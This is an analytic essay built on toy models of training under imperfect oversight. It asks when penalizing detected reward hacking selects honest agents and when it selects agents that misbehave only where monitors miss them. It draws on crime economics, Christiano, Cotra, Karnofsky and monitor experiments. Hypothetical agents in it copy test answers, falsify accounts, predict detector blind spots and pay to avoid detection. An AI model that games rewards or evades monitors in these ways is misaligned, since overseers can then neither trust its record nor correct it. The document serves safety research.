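# Toy models of whether training under imperfect oversight selects honest or detection-sensitive policies

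## Why penalized data can fit two different policies

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI companies use this method to turn language models, which are first trained to predict text, into assistants that write code and answer questions. The scoring can be flawed. For example, a coding agent can earn full reward for a program that does not work by copying the tests' expected answers into it. Developers who notice this often add a detector (a second AI model, an automatic check or a human reviewer) and take reward away whenever it flags an attempt.

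No detector catches everything, so training penalizes some misbehaviour and rewards some. The agent may learn to stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave only where the detector would miss it. The log of flags looks equally clean in both cases. Several small formal models are designed to predict which outcome to expect, using a few quantities and little more than arithmetic.

### Three policies and four quantities

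A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. For a neural network, it is the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. In the simplest models, every episode offers one chance to misbehave, and there are three policies to compare. The **honest policy** never misbehaves, whether or not it would be caught. The **indiscriminate policy** always misbehaves. The **detection-sensitive policy** misbehaves only when it predicts that the detector will miss the misbehavior. When training on penalized data produces the detection-sensitive policy instead of the honest one, the outcome is **evasive generalization**.

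Four quantities describe the incentives:

- *d*, the detection rate: the share of misbehaviour that the detector flags.
- *f*, the false positive rate: the share of honest behaviour that the detector wrongly flags.
- *g*, the gain: the extra reward that undetected misbehaviour earns over honest behaviour.
- *P*, the penalty: the reward lost, relative to honest behaviour, when the detector catches misbehaviour.

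If honest work earns 0, detected misbehaviour earns −*P*, net of any gain from misbehaving. The running example sets *g* = 1 and *P* = 2, so undetected misbehaviour earns +1 and detected misbehaviour earns −2.

### Ten episodes

Suppose an agent works for a small company over ten episodes. In six of them it writes code and could cheat by copying in the test answers, but a reviewer runs the code the next day and always catches this. In the other four it prepares the accounts and could overstate the profits, and nobody audits them. The detection rate over the ten chances to cheat is 0.6. For now, the reviewer never flags honest work, so *f* = 0.

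| Episode | Task | Misbehaviour would be | Honest | Indiscriminate | Detection-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | code | caught | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | code | caught | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | accounts | missed | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | code | caught | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | code | caught | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | accounts | missed | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 7 | code | caught | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 8 | accounts | missed | 0 | +1 | +1 |
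| 9 | code | caught | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 10 | accounts | missed | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | | **0** | **−8** | **+4** |

The penalties work against the indiscriminate policy, which finishes eight points behind the honest policy. They would fail if the reviewer caught only two episodes in ten, since eight gains of 1 outweigh two losses of 2. Whether they work depends on *d*, *g* and *P* together. The penalties have no effect on the detection-sensitive policy because, like the honest policy, it never incurs one. In that sense, the penalized data fit both policies.

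The detection-sensitive policy earns four more points of total reward than the honest policy, all from episodes the reviewer missed. So the penalties don't distinguish the two policies, and the unpunished gains push training towards the worse one.

False positives can widen the gap. Suppose the reviewer wrongly flags one honest piece of work in ten, with the same penalty of 2. If that happens in episode 2, where both policies do honest work, both lose 2 and the gap stays at 4. If it happens in episode 8, where the reviewer would have passed the doctored accounts, the honest policy falls to −2 while the detection-sensitive policy still gets +4, and the gap grows to 6. The gap therefore depends on which episodes are wrongly flagged as well as how many.

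### Training as selection

Treating training as selection means modeling it with a set of candidate policies, a weight on each before training, and a rule that raises or lowers each weight according to how well the policy scores. This leaves out the step-by-step adjustment of the network's parameters. The starting weight, or prior weight, represents the policy's probability before any penalties, given the network's architecture and what it learned earlier.

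Suppose, as a made-up example, that the prior weight is 90% on the honest policy, 9% on the indiscriminate one and 1% on the detection-sensitive one, and that each point of reward doubles a policy's weight. After the ten episodes, the honest policy has a score of 0, so its weight stays at 0.90. The indiscriminate policy's weight shrinks by a factor of 2⁸ = 256, to about 0.0004, and the detection-sensitive policy's weight grows by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, to 0.16. After rescaling the weights to sum to one, the honest policy has about 85%, the detection-sensitive policy about 15% and the indiscriminate policy almost nothing. A developer watching the flags would see a complete success, even though the probability of having a detection-sensitive agent has risen from 1% to about 15%.

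In a rerun without the unpunished gains, missed misbehaviour earns exactly what honest work earns. The honest policy starts out 90 times as probable as the detection-sensitive one and stays that way. The penalties don't change this ratio, so the prior odds alone determine which policy is more probable after training.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris generalized this approach in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat an AI system as a bundle of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what it does, and ask which patterns lead to behaviour that gets those same patterns reinforced. They compare the procedure to Bayesian updating, in which evidence revises a starting probability. They argue that the prediction should be a draw from the reweighted distribution rather than the top scorer, because real training does not optimize arbitrarily hard.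 In the made-up case, this gives the detection-sensitive policy a probability of 15%, even though it has the best score of the three.

This arithmetic doesn't require the network to reason about being caught. An agent with two unconnected habits, programming carefully and giving flattering accounts of its work, matches the detection-sensitive column in every row of the table, even if it has no representation of the reviewer. Mallen and Shlegeris explicitly use "motivation" as a device for predicting outputs from inputs, without claiming that the network contains any motivation-shaped mechanism. They describe several kinds of system that all reach maximal reward in their model: one that pursues reward for its own sake, one that pursues reward as a means to some long-term goal, and one with a patchwork of narrow drives that happens to suit the training tasks.

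Systems that behave identically in training can act very differently in deployment, as a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out. On a new kind of unaudited task, the agent with two habits has no particular reason to cheat, but an agent that works out which tasks are unaudited probably would.

Comparing finished policies by their scores also ignores the order of events in training. Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a system that tries a trick early, gets caught a few times and never tries anything like it again, even though a subtler version would have worked. The follow-up points out that selection also leaves out how a system's own reflection and deliberation affect its eventual motivations, an omission its author thinks may be more important.

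### Christiano's intended and instrumental policies

Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, drew this comparison in 2021, before the work on detectors, for a system that answers questions. Suppose a developer trains one AI both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. The developer trains it to answer using only questions that people can answer reliably, hoping it will be just as truthful on the rest. For example, if it bought a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when asked.

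Christiano called the hoped-for result the intended policy, which answers honestly and to the best of its ability. The instrumental policy answers well only because good answers achieve a low loss (the error score that training reduces). One simple version predicts what a human would answer and gives that answer. The two policies give the same answers to questions that people get right but differ where people are mistaken or deceived, which is where a truthful system would be most useful.

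The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a version of the same contrast, in which a system reports on a diamond in a guarded room. A "direct translator" reports what is true according to the system's model of the room, and a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the cameras would conclude. Both say the diamond is there when it is. If the diamond is gone but the camera picture looks normal, only the simulator still says it is there.

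Christiano expected trouble for two main reasons. The less important one here is that a system that already models people may need little extra machinery to predict their answers, whereas translating its own picture of the world into plain language could take a lot. This is a claim about prior weights. Christiano sketched a way to cancel the predictor's advantage, and *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of joint work with him, identified numerous problems with the sketch and patches for some of them.

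The more important reason is that the labels contain some predictable mistakes. Suppose human labellers get 10 of 1,000 questions wrong in ways that a good model of people could predict. The intended policy disagrees with the labels 10 times and the dishonest instrumental policy never does, so the instrumental policy fits the data better. If each disagreement halves a policy's weight, ten of them shrink the intended policy's weight by a factor of 1,024, enough to cancel a starting advantage of 1,000 to 1. Collecting more data widens the gap because each new batch contains new mistakes. Christiano concluded that a developer who keeps collecting labels, keeps making occasional errors and has no special method for handling them will end up with the instrumental policy, however strongly the starting bias favours the intended one.

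As a partial remedy, Christiano suggested updating only against answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative. This drives *f* towards zero, which would stop training from penalizing honesty. But an honest policy that is never wrongly penalized would still score only as well as a rival policy that is never caught, and he said it was not obvious that the problem could be solved.

The instrumental policy is similar to the detection-sensitive policy, but the instrumental policy tracks the scoring in both directions. It exploits the detector's misses and would also abandon honest work that the detector wrongly flags. The detection-sensitive policy, as defined above, exploits only the misses.

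### Correcting only the caught cases

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) extended the argument from models that answer questions to models that act in the world. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, imagined a company that trains a highly capable model on human feedback and gives it negative reward whenever reviewers find something bad. A model that understands its own situation would do best by what she called playing the training game, which means looking as good as possible to the people who set the reward and disregarding their intent wherever the two conflict. Straightforward honesty can earn as much reward as this strategy only if the training data contain no situation in which the model could realize that dishonesty would earn more. The ten episodes contain four such situations. She argued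 that penalizing the discovered cases changes the best way to play the training game but does not remove the incentive to play it.

Her clearest account of the mechanism came in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. In her example, a model copies the unit tests into its code on Wednesday and also doctors some financial logs. Both tricks earn reward. On Thursday the developer discovers the first and reverses its reward, but nobody has noticed the second, which was subtler. Training has therefore pushed the model away from one trick and towards the other, rather than uniformly against bad behaviour.

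The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that if developers catch more than half of a model's deceit, the model learns that deceit loses reward on balance. That threshold is right only when the gain from undetected deceit and the penalty for detected deceit are the same size. Cotra thought the rule too crude. She allowed that if developers caught a random 70%, the model might well learn the intended lesson. In practice, though, they catch obvious misbehaviour and miss the kind that needs a deeper audit. She guessed that the model would end up with a messy mixture of some general aversion to deception and a tendency toward the kinds that went unpunished.

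Wiblin also objected that it seems perverse for punishing a behaviour to make a system better at it, when reinforcement learning generally produces more of what it rewards. Cotra answered that reinforcement learning is working normally in her story, since the caught behaviour does stop, but that it is unclear what changed inside the model. The model might have lost its tendency to deceive, or it might have kept the tendency and begun to look further ahead. She thought this was an empirical question on which people's intuitions differ a great deal. Some expect the dishonest policy to prevail even if the overseer errs only once in 10,000 cases. Others compare training to raising a child, who sometimes gets away with sneaking sweets but is usually caught, and who grows up with a general sense that going behind people's backs is a bad idea. Cotra wanted experiments that varied the overseer's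 error rate, say from zero to one in 10,000 to 1%, and then checked how the model behaved once it had become more capable than its overseer.

If training runs long enough, the selection arithmetic supports the first camp, since any steady reward advantage eventually outweighs any fixed prior. The child-raising view depends on training ending before that happens, or on a disposition formed early persisting.

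Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's manager at Open Philanthropy, separated the training game from more alarming possibilities. In his simple version, the system cares only about doing well within the current episode and is good at predicting which misdeeds reviewers will catch. Developers see bad behaviour, train against it, see less of it and conclude that the system has become safer, when they may only have taught it to be more careful about getting caught. He thought this was very likely by default, because labelling errors reward it directly. He thought deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well as part of a plan for some goal beyond the episode, was much less likely.

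A system that wants only a good score has no reason to hide misbehaviour that really does score well, so developers can give it the chance to misbehave, let the reward stand and watch what it does. Karnofsky worried that if developers instead keep going back to penalize incidents that audits uncover long afterwards, the system must anticipate human reactions over a longer period. A system trained that way could come to plan around audits far in the future, and from the outside it would look much like one with long-term aims of its own.

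## When misbehaviour pays: detection rate, penalty and gain

The ten-episode totals generalize to any detection rate, gain and penalty. The indiscriminate policy earns *g* with probability 1 − *d* and loses *P* with probability *d*. Its average advantage over honesty, per episode, is

(1 − *d*)*g* − *dP*

In the example this comes to 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.8, which matches the total of −8. The advantage is zero when (1 − *d*)*g* = *dP*. Adding *dg* to both sides gives *g* = *d*(*g* + *P*), so the break-even detection rate is

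*d*\* = *g* / (*g* + *P*)

Indiscriminate misbehaviour earns more than honesty below this rate and less above it. In the running example, the break-even rate is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. If the developer raises the penalty to 9, the break-even rate falls to 0.1. Only the ratio of penalty to gain matters, so halving the gain lowers the break-even rate as much as doubling the penalty.

The formula implies that a heavy penalty can make misbehaviour a losing choice on average even when checks are rare. With *P* = 99, a detector needs to catch just over 1% of misbehaviour. But an agent trains on a finite number of episodes, so it may never be penalised. If *d* = 0.02, each act of misbehaviour loses 1 on average, but an agent that misbehaves 50 times still has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of avoiding the penalty every time. In that case, every act of misbehaviour in its training has produced a gain.

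False positives raise the threshold. The honest policy now earns −*fP* on average instead of 0, while the indiscriminate policy, which does no honest work, earns the same as before. Setting the two equal gives

*d*\* = (*g* + *fP*) / (*g* + *P*)

With *f* = 0.1, the running example's threshold rises from 1/3 to 1.2/3 = 0.4. The proportional increase is larger when the penalty is heavy. At *P* = 9, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.19. The new threshold is a weighted average of 1 and *f*, with weights *g* and *P*. A larger penalty therefore lowers it towards *f* but never below, so a detector that flags honest work as often as misbehaviour is useless at any penalty.

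### Becker's economics of crime

The economist Gary Becker did this arithmetic for crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. He thought this removed the need for a special theory of criminal character, since offenders could have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. If *Y* is the income from an offence, *F* is the money value of the punishment and *p* is the probability of conviction, then the expected income from the offence is *Y* − *pF* for someone indifferent to risk.

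Becker's offender keeps the gain *Y* even when convicted, so the fine *F* has to cancel the gain and also impose the loss. In the notation used here, *Y* = *g* and *F* = *g* + *P*, so the expected payoff *Y* − *pF* is zero at *p* = *g*/(*g* + *P*), the same break-even rate. The running example corresponds to a fine of 3, which leaves a convicted offender with 1 − 3 = −2.

The difference in bookkeeping can mislead a developer. Suppose the detector subtracts 2 from a flagged attempt, but the attempt still receives its +1 task score. The attempt ends at −1, so *P* is 1 and the break-even rate is 1/2 instead of 1/3. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), which proposes deterring false reports in supply chains by making the parties forfeit a stake, derives the required stake for both cases. If detection cancels the gain, the stake must exceed (1 − *p*)/*p* times the gain. If the liar keeps the gain, it must exceed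 1/*p* times the gain. At a detection rate of 1/3, those multiples are 2 and 3. The proposal treats the larger one as the safer design target.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026) apply the formula to AI agents in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*. They model a trading agent that can misreport a proposal to a risk-managing agent, gaining *V* if the proposal goes through and losing *L* if an audit exposes it. When honest and dishonest reports take equal effort to produce, misreporting stops being worthwhile at a detection rate of *V*/(*V* + *L*). Their printed condition for unequal effort has a sign error, so it requires a higher detection rate when a false report takes more effort to write, whereas their payoffs imply a lower one.

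Becker's best-known conclusion is that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the loss to society is smallest when *p* is close to zero and *F* is high enough to compensate. Only the product *pF* affects such offenders, and catching people costs money. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) make the same argument in their dictionary entry *Law, public enforcement of*. Whenever the fine is below its maximum, the state can raise it, cut detection to match, and keep the same deterrence for less money. Reinforcement learning ordinarily maximizes average reward, which amounts to indifference to risk, so the argument seems to carry over to a developer who pays for every audit.

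Becker's analysis of law enforcement carries over to training less well than it seems, partly because the aims differ. His authority weighs the harm of offences against the cost of preventing them, and Polinsky and Shavell explain that its best policy leaves some harmful acts undeterred to save on enforcement. A developer who wants no misbehaviour has a simpler goal, for which Becker recommended raising the probability of conviction close to 1 and setting the punishment above the gain.

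False positives weaken the case for heavy fines too. Polinsky and Shavell point out that wrongful convictions reduce deterrence, because they narrow the difference between what a guilty person and an innocent one can expect to pay, and that the risk of wrongful conviction discourages people from useful activities. The counterpart in training would be an agent that avoids legitimate methods because they resemble cheating, which the three-policy model leaves out.

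### How the penalty drops out

Becker's offender knows the odds of conviction but cannot tell which offences will lead to one. Now give the detection-sensitive policy perfect foresight, so that it always knows which episodes the detector would miss. It earns *g* in that share of episodes, 1 − *d*, and 0 in the rest. Its average advantage over honesty is

(1 − *d*)*g*

The penalty no longer appears in the expression, so the advantage is the same whether *P* is 2 or 2 million. It is also positive at every detection rate below 1, as long as *g* is positive. At *d* = 0.99 the policy gains only 0.01 per episode, but that adds up to 10 points over a thousand episodes, and the honest policy cannot make up the difference.

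The table gives both advantages with *g* = 1.

| Detection rate | Indiscriminate, *P* = 2 | Indiscriminate, *P* = 9 | Detection-sensitive, any *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.1 | −2.0 | +0.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −4.0 | +0.5 |
| 0.7 | −1.1 | −6.0 | +0.3 |
| 0.9 | −1.7 | −8.0 | +0.1 |

At *d* = 0.3 and *P* = 2, the detection rate is just below break-even, so indiscriminate misbehaviour still yields a small net gain. In every other case it yields a net loss, which is large under the heavier penalty. The values in the last column depend only on the detection rate.

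The detection-sensitive policy earns *dP* more per episode than the indiscriminate one, so an indiscriminate agent would earn that much more by learning to predict the detector. At *d* = 0.5, this is 1 point with a penalty of 2 and 4.5 points with a penalty of 9. Becoming honest would earn it 0.5 and 4 points more, respectively. A heavy penalty therefore gives an agent a strong reason to abandon indiscriminate misbehaviour, but at this detection rate, predicting the detector perfectly earns half a point more than honesty whatever the penalty. An agent that predicts the detector imperfectly will sometimes be penalised, so its advantage over honesty depends on *P*.

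False positives also make the penalty matter, but a larger penalty then favours the detection-sensitive policy, because that policy escapes the false positives that fall where it misbehaves. If they fall evenly across episodes, its advantage over honesty becomes (1 − *d*)(*g* + *fP*). In the company example, with *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.1, that is 0.48 per episode, compared with 0.4 without false positives. Raising the penalty to 9 increases the advantage to 0.76.

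Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the probability of conviction deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk. Perfect foresight would produce the same pattern even if offenders didn't like risk, because someone who can tell when the police are absent can ignore the length of the sentence and loses income only when police coverage expands.

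### When misbehaviour varies in reward and visibility

The calculations so far assume one kind of misbehaviour with one gain. Most tasks allow several kinds, and those with larger gains are often easier to detect. Suppose the company's agent can misbehave conspicuously, for a gain of 1 and a 50% chance of being caught, or discreetly, for a gain of 0.4 and a 10% chance of being caught. The agent knows these probabilities but cannot predict whether it will be caught in a given case. On average, conspicuous misbehaviour earns 0.5 − 0.5*P* and discreet misbehaviour earns 0.36 − 0.1*P*.

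| Penalty | Conspicuous | Discreet | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.36 | conspicuous |
| 1 | 0.00 | +0.26 | discreet |
| 2 | −0.50 | +0.16 | discreet |
| 4 | −1.50 | −0.04 | honesty |

The agent switches from conspicuous to discreet misbehaviour at a penalty of 0.35 and becomes honest only at 3.6. A developer who raised the penalty from 0 to 2 would see flags fall from 50 to 10 per hundred episodes, but the agent would still misbehave in every episode.

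This happens because a penalty lowers the average reward for each kind of misbehaviour by *dP*, which is larger for kinds that are detected more often. A given kind stops being worthwhile when *P* reaches *g*(1 − *d*)/*d*, which is 1 for the conspicuous kind and 3.6 for the discreet kind. Honesty wins only when *P* exceeds this threshold for every available kind of misbehaviour. Misbehaviour that gains only 0.05 but escapes detection 999 times in 1,000 would require a penalty of about 50.

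As the penalty rises, the agent passes through a discreet stage only when discretion cuts the odds of detection by a larger factor than it cuts the gain. In the table's example, the odds fall ninefold, from 1:1 to 1:9, while the gain falls by a factor of 2.5. If the detector instead caught discreet misbehaviour 40% of the time, a penalty of 0.6 would be enough to deter it. That is less than the penalty needed to deter conspicuous misbehaviour, so the agent would go straight from conspicuous misbehaviour to honesty.

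Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, give a continuous version. Their detection frontier, φ(*r*), is the lowest probability of detection at which an agent can obtain a reward of at least *r*. The agent chooses *r* to maximize

*r* − λφ(*r*)

where λ is the weight it places on being caught. λ plays the part of Becker's fine, since the agent keeps *r* and pays λ on top. If φ rises ever more steeply as *r* grows, the best interior choice satisfies φ′(*r*\*) = 1/λ. One more unit of reward raises the expected punishment by λφ′, and the agent stops where that cost equals the unit gained. It misbehaves at all only if the best value of *r* − λφ(*r*) exceeds the reward *R*ₕ for a compliant solution.

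As a made-up example, let the frontier be φ(*r*) = *r*² for rewards between 0 and 1, and let compliant work earn 0.1. For λ of 0.5 or more, the agent's best choice on the frontier is *r*\* = 1/(2λ), which is worth 1/(4λ) to it.

| λ | Reward sought | Chance of detection | Value to the agent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.50 | misbehaves |
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.25 | misbehaves |
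| 2 | 0.25 | 6% | 0.125 | misbehaves |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.10 | indifferent |
| 3 | 0.17 | 3% | 0.083 | works honestly for 0.1 |

As λ grows fivefold, the reward the agent seeks falls to a fifth and its chance of detection to a twenty-fifth. Throughout that range it does at least as well by misbehaving as by complying, and beyond it the agent switches to complying. The developer can make the agent switch at a lower λ by increasing the reward for compliant solutions. If that reward were 0.25, the agent would switch at λ = 1. If it were zero, the agent would never switch, because on this frontier a small enough offence is almost never detected.

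If the frontier is a straight line, φ(*r*) = *r*, the agent gains nothing from moderation, so it takes the maximum reward until λ reaches 0.9 and is honest from then on. Whether harsher penalties lead an agent through subtler misbehaviour or straight to honesty therefore depends on the shape of the frontier, which the task and the detector determine. What matters is how quickly visibility falls as the gains shrink.

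The reward in these models is a training score, which need not track harm. Doctoring accounts may score lower than copying test answers but do the company far more damage. In the literature on law enforcement, marginal deterrence is the idea that punishments influence which offence people choose as well as whether they offend. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim. If kidnapping already carries the maximum sentence, the kidnapper has no legal reason to spare the victim. They describe two remedies, making sanctions rise with harm and concentrating detection on the worst acts. The first has a drawback, because penalties for lesser offences may have to be so low that people commit them freely. A developer who applies one flat penalty to everything the detector flags is using neither remedy. The agent will then choose whichever of two equally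 detectable kinds of misbehaviour scores higher, however harmful it is.

### Paying to avoid detection

An agent may also be able to make the same misbehaviour harder to detect, at some cost. Suppose that by spending *c* it lowers its chance of detection from *d*₀ to *d*₁. Each detection it avoids saves the penalty and preserves the gain, so the expense is worthwhile when

(*d*₀ − *d*₁)(*g* + *P*) > *c*

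A larger penalty makes this condition easier to satisfy. If *g* = 1 and avoidance lowers the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.1 at a cost of 0.6, avoidance is worthwhile once *P* exceeds 0.5. Misbehaviour with avoidance then has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.1*P*, which stays positive until *P* reaches 3. Without avoidance, a penalty of 1 would be enough to reduce the expected payoff to zero.

The economist Arun Malik added this possibility to Becker's framework in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990). He found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one, because offenders spend resources to lower their chance of being caught and fined. Heyes (1994), in *Endogenous Inspectability*, cites extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere had made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. Malik objects to heavy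 fines because avoidance wastes resources, but a developer may not care much about an agent's wasted effort. The lost detections matter more, because they remove the evidence the developer would use to judge whether the penalties are working.

Later work on avoidance partly restored the case for the maximal fine. Langlais (2006), in *Detection avoidance and deterrence*, extended Malik's model to a case where offenders' avoidance efforts and public spending on detection are strategic complements, meaning that more of one raises the return to the other. He found that the maximal fine is always efficient if offenders' avoidance responds more to how often they are punished than to how severely. In the same model, harsher enforcement can lead to fewer arrests but more crime. Langlais considers this compatible with good policy because his measure also includes offenders' gains and the cost of enforcement.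 For a developer who reads falling flags as a sign of success, the same outcome would be a failure, because misbehaviour would have increased.

In a model by Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013), tougher punishment leads criminals to spend more on avoidance, which lowers the probability of detection, and they then choose a more severe offence. Applied to price-fixing, the model predicts that a higher fine can raise the overcharge instead of deterring more cartels. In the frontier model, by contrast, a larger λ always lowers the reward sought because the frontier stays fixed, whereas avoidance spending can lower the whole curve. The price-fixing prediction holds only when a leniency programme reduces penalties for cartel members who report the cartel, so it is better treated as a possible exception than as the usual result.

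*Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that the best fine is the maximum when inspections are unannounced, but may be lower when violators know about them in advance. For a detection-sensitive policy with perfect foresight, every inspection is effectively announced. All of these calculations hold the detector fixed, and their results would change if the overseer audited more as flags became rarer.

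### When honesty pays at least as well

Honesty earns at least as much as a policy with perfect foresight in two situations. The first is when the gain from misbehaviour is zero or less. For example, if the company scored the agent's code on tests the agent could never see, copying the visible answers would earn nothing extra. The second is when the detector never misses any available kind of misbehaviour. A high average detection rate isn't enough, because if a detector catches 99.9% of all misbehaviour but misses one rare kind entirely, the policy can still collect the full gain from that kind.

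When *g* = 0 or *d* = 1, the two policies tie, and the choice between them depends only on the prior odds. When *d* = 1, the detection-sensitive policy never misbehaves in training, so its record there matches the honest policy's. Training strictly favours honesty only if the gain is negative and the detector would miss some misbehaviour, because only then does the detection-sensitive policy lose reward by misbehaving undetected.

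If false positives fall evenly across episodes, even a gain of zero is too high, and the condition becomes *g* ≤ −*fP*. With *f* = 0.1, undetected misbehaviour must earn at least 0.2 less than unflagged honest work if the penalty is 2, and at least 0.9 less if the penalty is 9.

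## Whether the detector's errors can be predicted

The penalty dropped out of the earlier comparison because the detection-sensitive policy had perfect foresight. A real agent has to guess, and some of its guesses will be wrong. Let ε, the prediction error, be the share of detectable cases that the policy wrongly takes to be safe. In those cases it misbehaves and loses *P*. It still earns *g* in every case the detector misses, so its average advantage over honesty is

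(1 − *d*)*g* − *dεP*

This is positive only when

ε < (1 − *d*)*g* / (*dP*)

In the company example, the agent gains 4 points by overstating profits in the four unaudited episodes. It loses 2 points for each coding episode it mistakes for a safe one. Two such mistakes in the six coding episodes cancel the gain, which matches the formula's limit of 1/3 for *d* = 0.6 and *P* = 2. The table shows the limit for other values, with *g* = 1.

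| Detection rate | Largest ε that still pays, *P* = 2 | Largest ε that still pays, *P* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 33% | 3.3% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 0.56% |
| 0.99 | 0.51% | 0.051% |

At a detection rate of 0.9, an agent breaks even if it misjudges one detectable case in 18 under the lighter penalty, or one in 180 under the heavier penalty. The penalty matters again, but only in proportion to the fraction ε of detectable cases that the agent misjudges, because *P* enters the payoff as ε*P*. Setting ε to 0 gives the policy with perfect foresight, and setting it to 1 gives the indiscriminate policy. The break-even detection rate is *g*/(*g* + ε*P*). With *P* = 2, it is 33% for the indiscriminate policy and 83% for an agent that misjudges one detectable case in ten. The developer would have to raise the penalty to 20 to bring that agent's rate down to 33%.

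Developers usually measure *d* on examples of misbehaviour that they collected beforehand. A detection-sensitive policy avoids most of the cases that the detector would catch, so the detection rate on the misbehaviour it actually commits is lower:

*d*′ = *dε* / (*dε* + 1 − *d*)

At *d* = 0.9 on the test set and ε = 5.6%, the same detector's rate on the agent, *d*′, is 1/3, which is the break-even rate for *P* = 2. The simple rule from the economics of crime therefore holds for this policy too, if the developer applies it to *d*′.

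### Random and systematic errors

How low ε can go depends on the detector as much as on the agent. Suppose the company's reviewer catches 90% of misbehaviour, and dice decide which 10% slips through. The agent can choose when to misbehave by any rule it likes, but nothing it sees is related to the dice. If it misbehaves in a share *q* of episodes, it exploits a share *q* of the reviewer's misses and also runs into a share *q* of the catches. Its advantage over honesty is

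*q*[(1 − *d*)*g* − *dP*]

The bracket is the indiscriminate policy's payoff. Choosing which episodes to misbehave in cannot change its sign, so the simple break-even rate, *g*/(*g* + *P*), applies again. With *P* = 2, each act of misbehaviour loses 1.7 points on average, so the agent's best policy is to stop misbehaving.

Suppose the reviewer catches 98% of misbehaviour in coding jobs, which make up nine jobs in ten, and 18% in accounting jobs, which make up the rest. The overall detection rate is 90%. If an agent gains 1 when it goes undetected and loses 2 when caught, falsifying only the accounts earns it an average of 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46 per accounting job. The developer would need a penalty above about 4.6 to deter this. If the reviewer instead missed 10% of misbehaviour at random, a penalty of 0.12 would be enough.

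The overall error rate matters only if the agent can't distinguish the kinds of work the detector judges well from those it judges badly. Whether the errors are random therefore depends on the agent as well as the detector, and a more perceptive agent might find a pattern in errors that look random to a weaker one. Automatic detectors are at a disadvantage here because a program that always gives the same verdict on the same piece of work repeats its mistakes. Training can reinforce whatever the detector missed, even if the agent doesn't understand why the detector missed it.

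### An experiment with both kinds of error

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, against detectors of both types. They ran the model without written reasoning on three tasks with flawed scoring and did not prompt it to exploit the flaws. In the coding task, the model can earn full marks by replacing the function that runs the tests instead of solving the problem. In the medical task, it can earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing facts. They repeated each condition ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data.

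They used two realistic detectors. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was a larger language model that judged the finished answer. For comparison, they simulated detectors by running the real tests to get the true labels, then flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of them. The simulated detector with 90% accuracy has *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1, and its mistakes follow no pattern. There was reason to expect trouble from the realistic detectors, because Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, had found at OpenAI that penalizing what a monitor saw in a model's reasoning could leave the cheating in place and make the reasoning less revealing.

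In the coding task, an answer earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests. A flag costs 3. A successful hack therefore earns 3.5 if the detector misses it and 0.5 if the detector catches it. With the 90% detector, that averages

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

The expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.5 plus 3 times the probability of solving the problem. Wong and colleagues put the solve rate at about 35% around the time hacking broke out, which gives 1.55. False positives on a tenth of attempts reduce this by 0.3 to about 1.25, which is 0.45 more than the expected reward for hacking. Wong and colleagues describe the wrongly flagged attempts as correct ones, but the figure of 1.25 requires flags on a tenth of all honest attempts.

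They report these two numbers and no general condition. The following one is an extrapolation from their payoffs. If *s* is the solve rate, hacking earns 3.5 − 3*d* and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3*s* − 3*f*, so hacking pays when

*d* < 1 − *s* + *f*

The condition is easier to read as *d* − *f* < 1 − *s*. The required margin between how often the detector flags hacks and how often it flags honest work is the probability that an honest attempt fails. In the notation used earlier, the gain is 3(1 − *s*), or 1.95, and the penalty relative to an average honest attempt is 3*s*, or only 1.05.

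| Simulated detector | *d* | *f* | Hacking earns | Honest attempt earns | Better paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.25 | honesty |
| 70% accurate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.65 | hacking |
| 50% accurate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.05 | hacking |

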